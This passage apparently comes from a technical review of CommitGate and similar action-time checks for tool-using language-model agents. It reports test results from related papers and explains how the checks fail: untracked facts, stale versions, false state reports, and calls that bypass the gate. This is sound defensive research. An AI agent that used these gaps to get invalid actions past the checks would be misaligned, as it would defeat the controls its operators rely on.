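The executor also can't check a fact that the policy leaves out. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that checks the current state as an action takes effect. On an outside set of tests, it allowed all 700 legitimate cases and correctly handled every case that involved only the facts it tracked. But it let invalid actions through in 25% of all attacks, because those attacks broke rules about facts it didn't track.

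Those tests came from *CONTINUITY* (2026), which studies how security-relevant facts get lost as a request passes from one safeguard to another. The boundary-state paper also reports test results for an imitation of CommitGate, with invalid actions in 44.5% of cases, compared with none for CONTINUITY. Santos-Grueiro objects that the imitation used a different policy and executor, and that the tests cover additional rules about where data came from and how it had changed. The 44.5% is therefore poor evidence about CommitGate's own code, but it suggests that a company would need a much broader policy to stop those attacks.

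When Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY's code, it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8, because CONTINUITY leaves that check to the application. But it refused a permit that had been withdrawn before it expired, whereas a CommitGate reservation would still have worked in that case.

False information can defeat the check too. In one test, the part of CommitGate that looks up current facts wrongly reported that outdated evidence was current, and the first check passed on all three services. An executor that looks up the facts itself can catch this error. But if the approval service misreports whether an approval is live, the executor has no more reliable source to check.

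Finally, the action has to reach the executor. In the LangChain tests, one call skipped CommitGate's first check and went directly to the ticket service, whose own check refused it. A call that also bypassed the ticket service would not have been checked.
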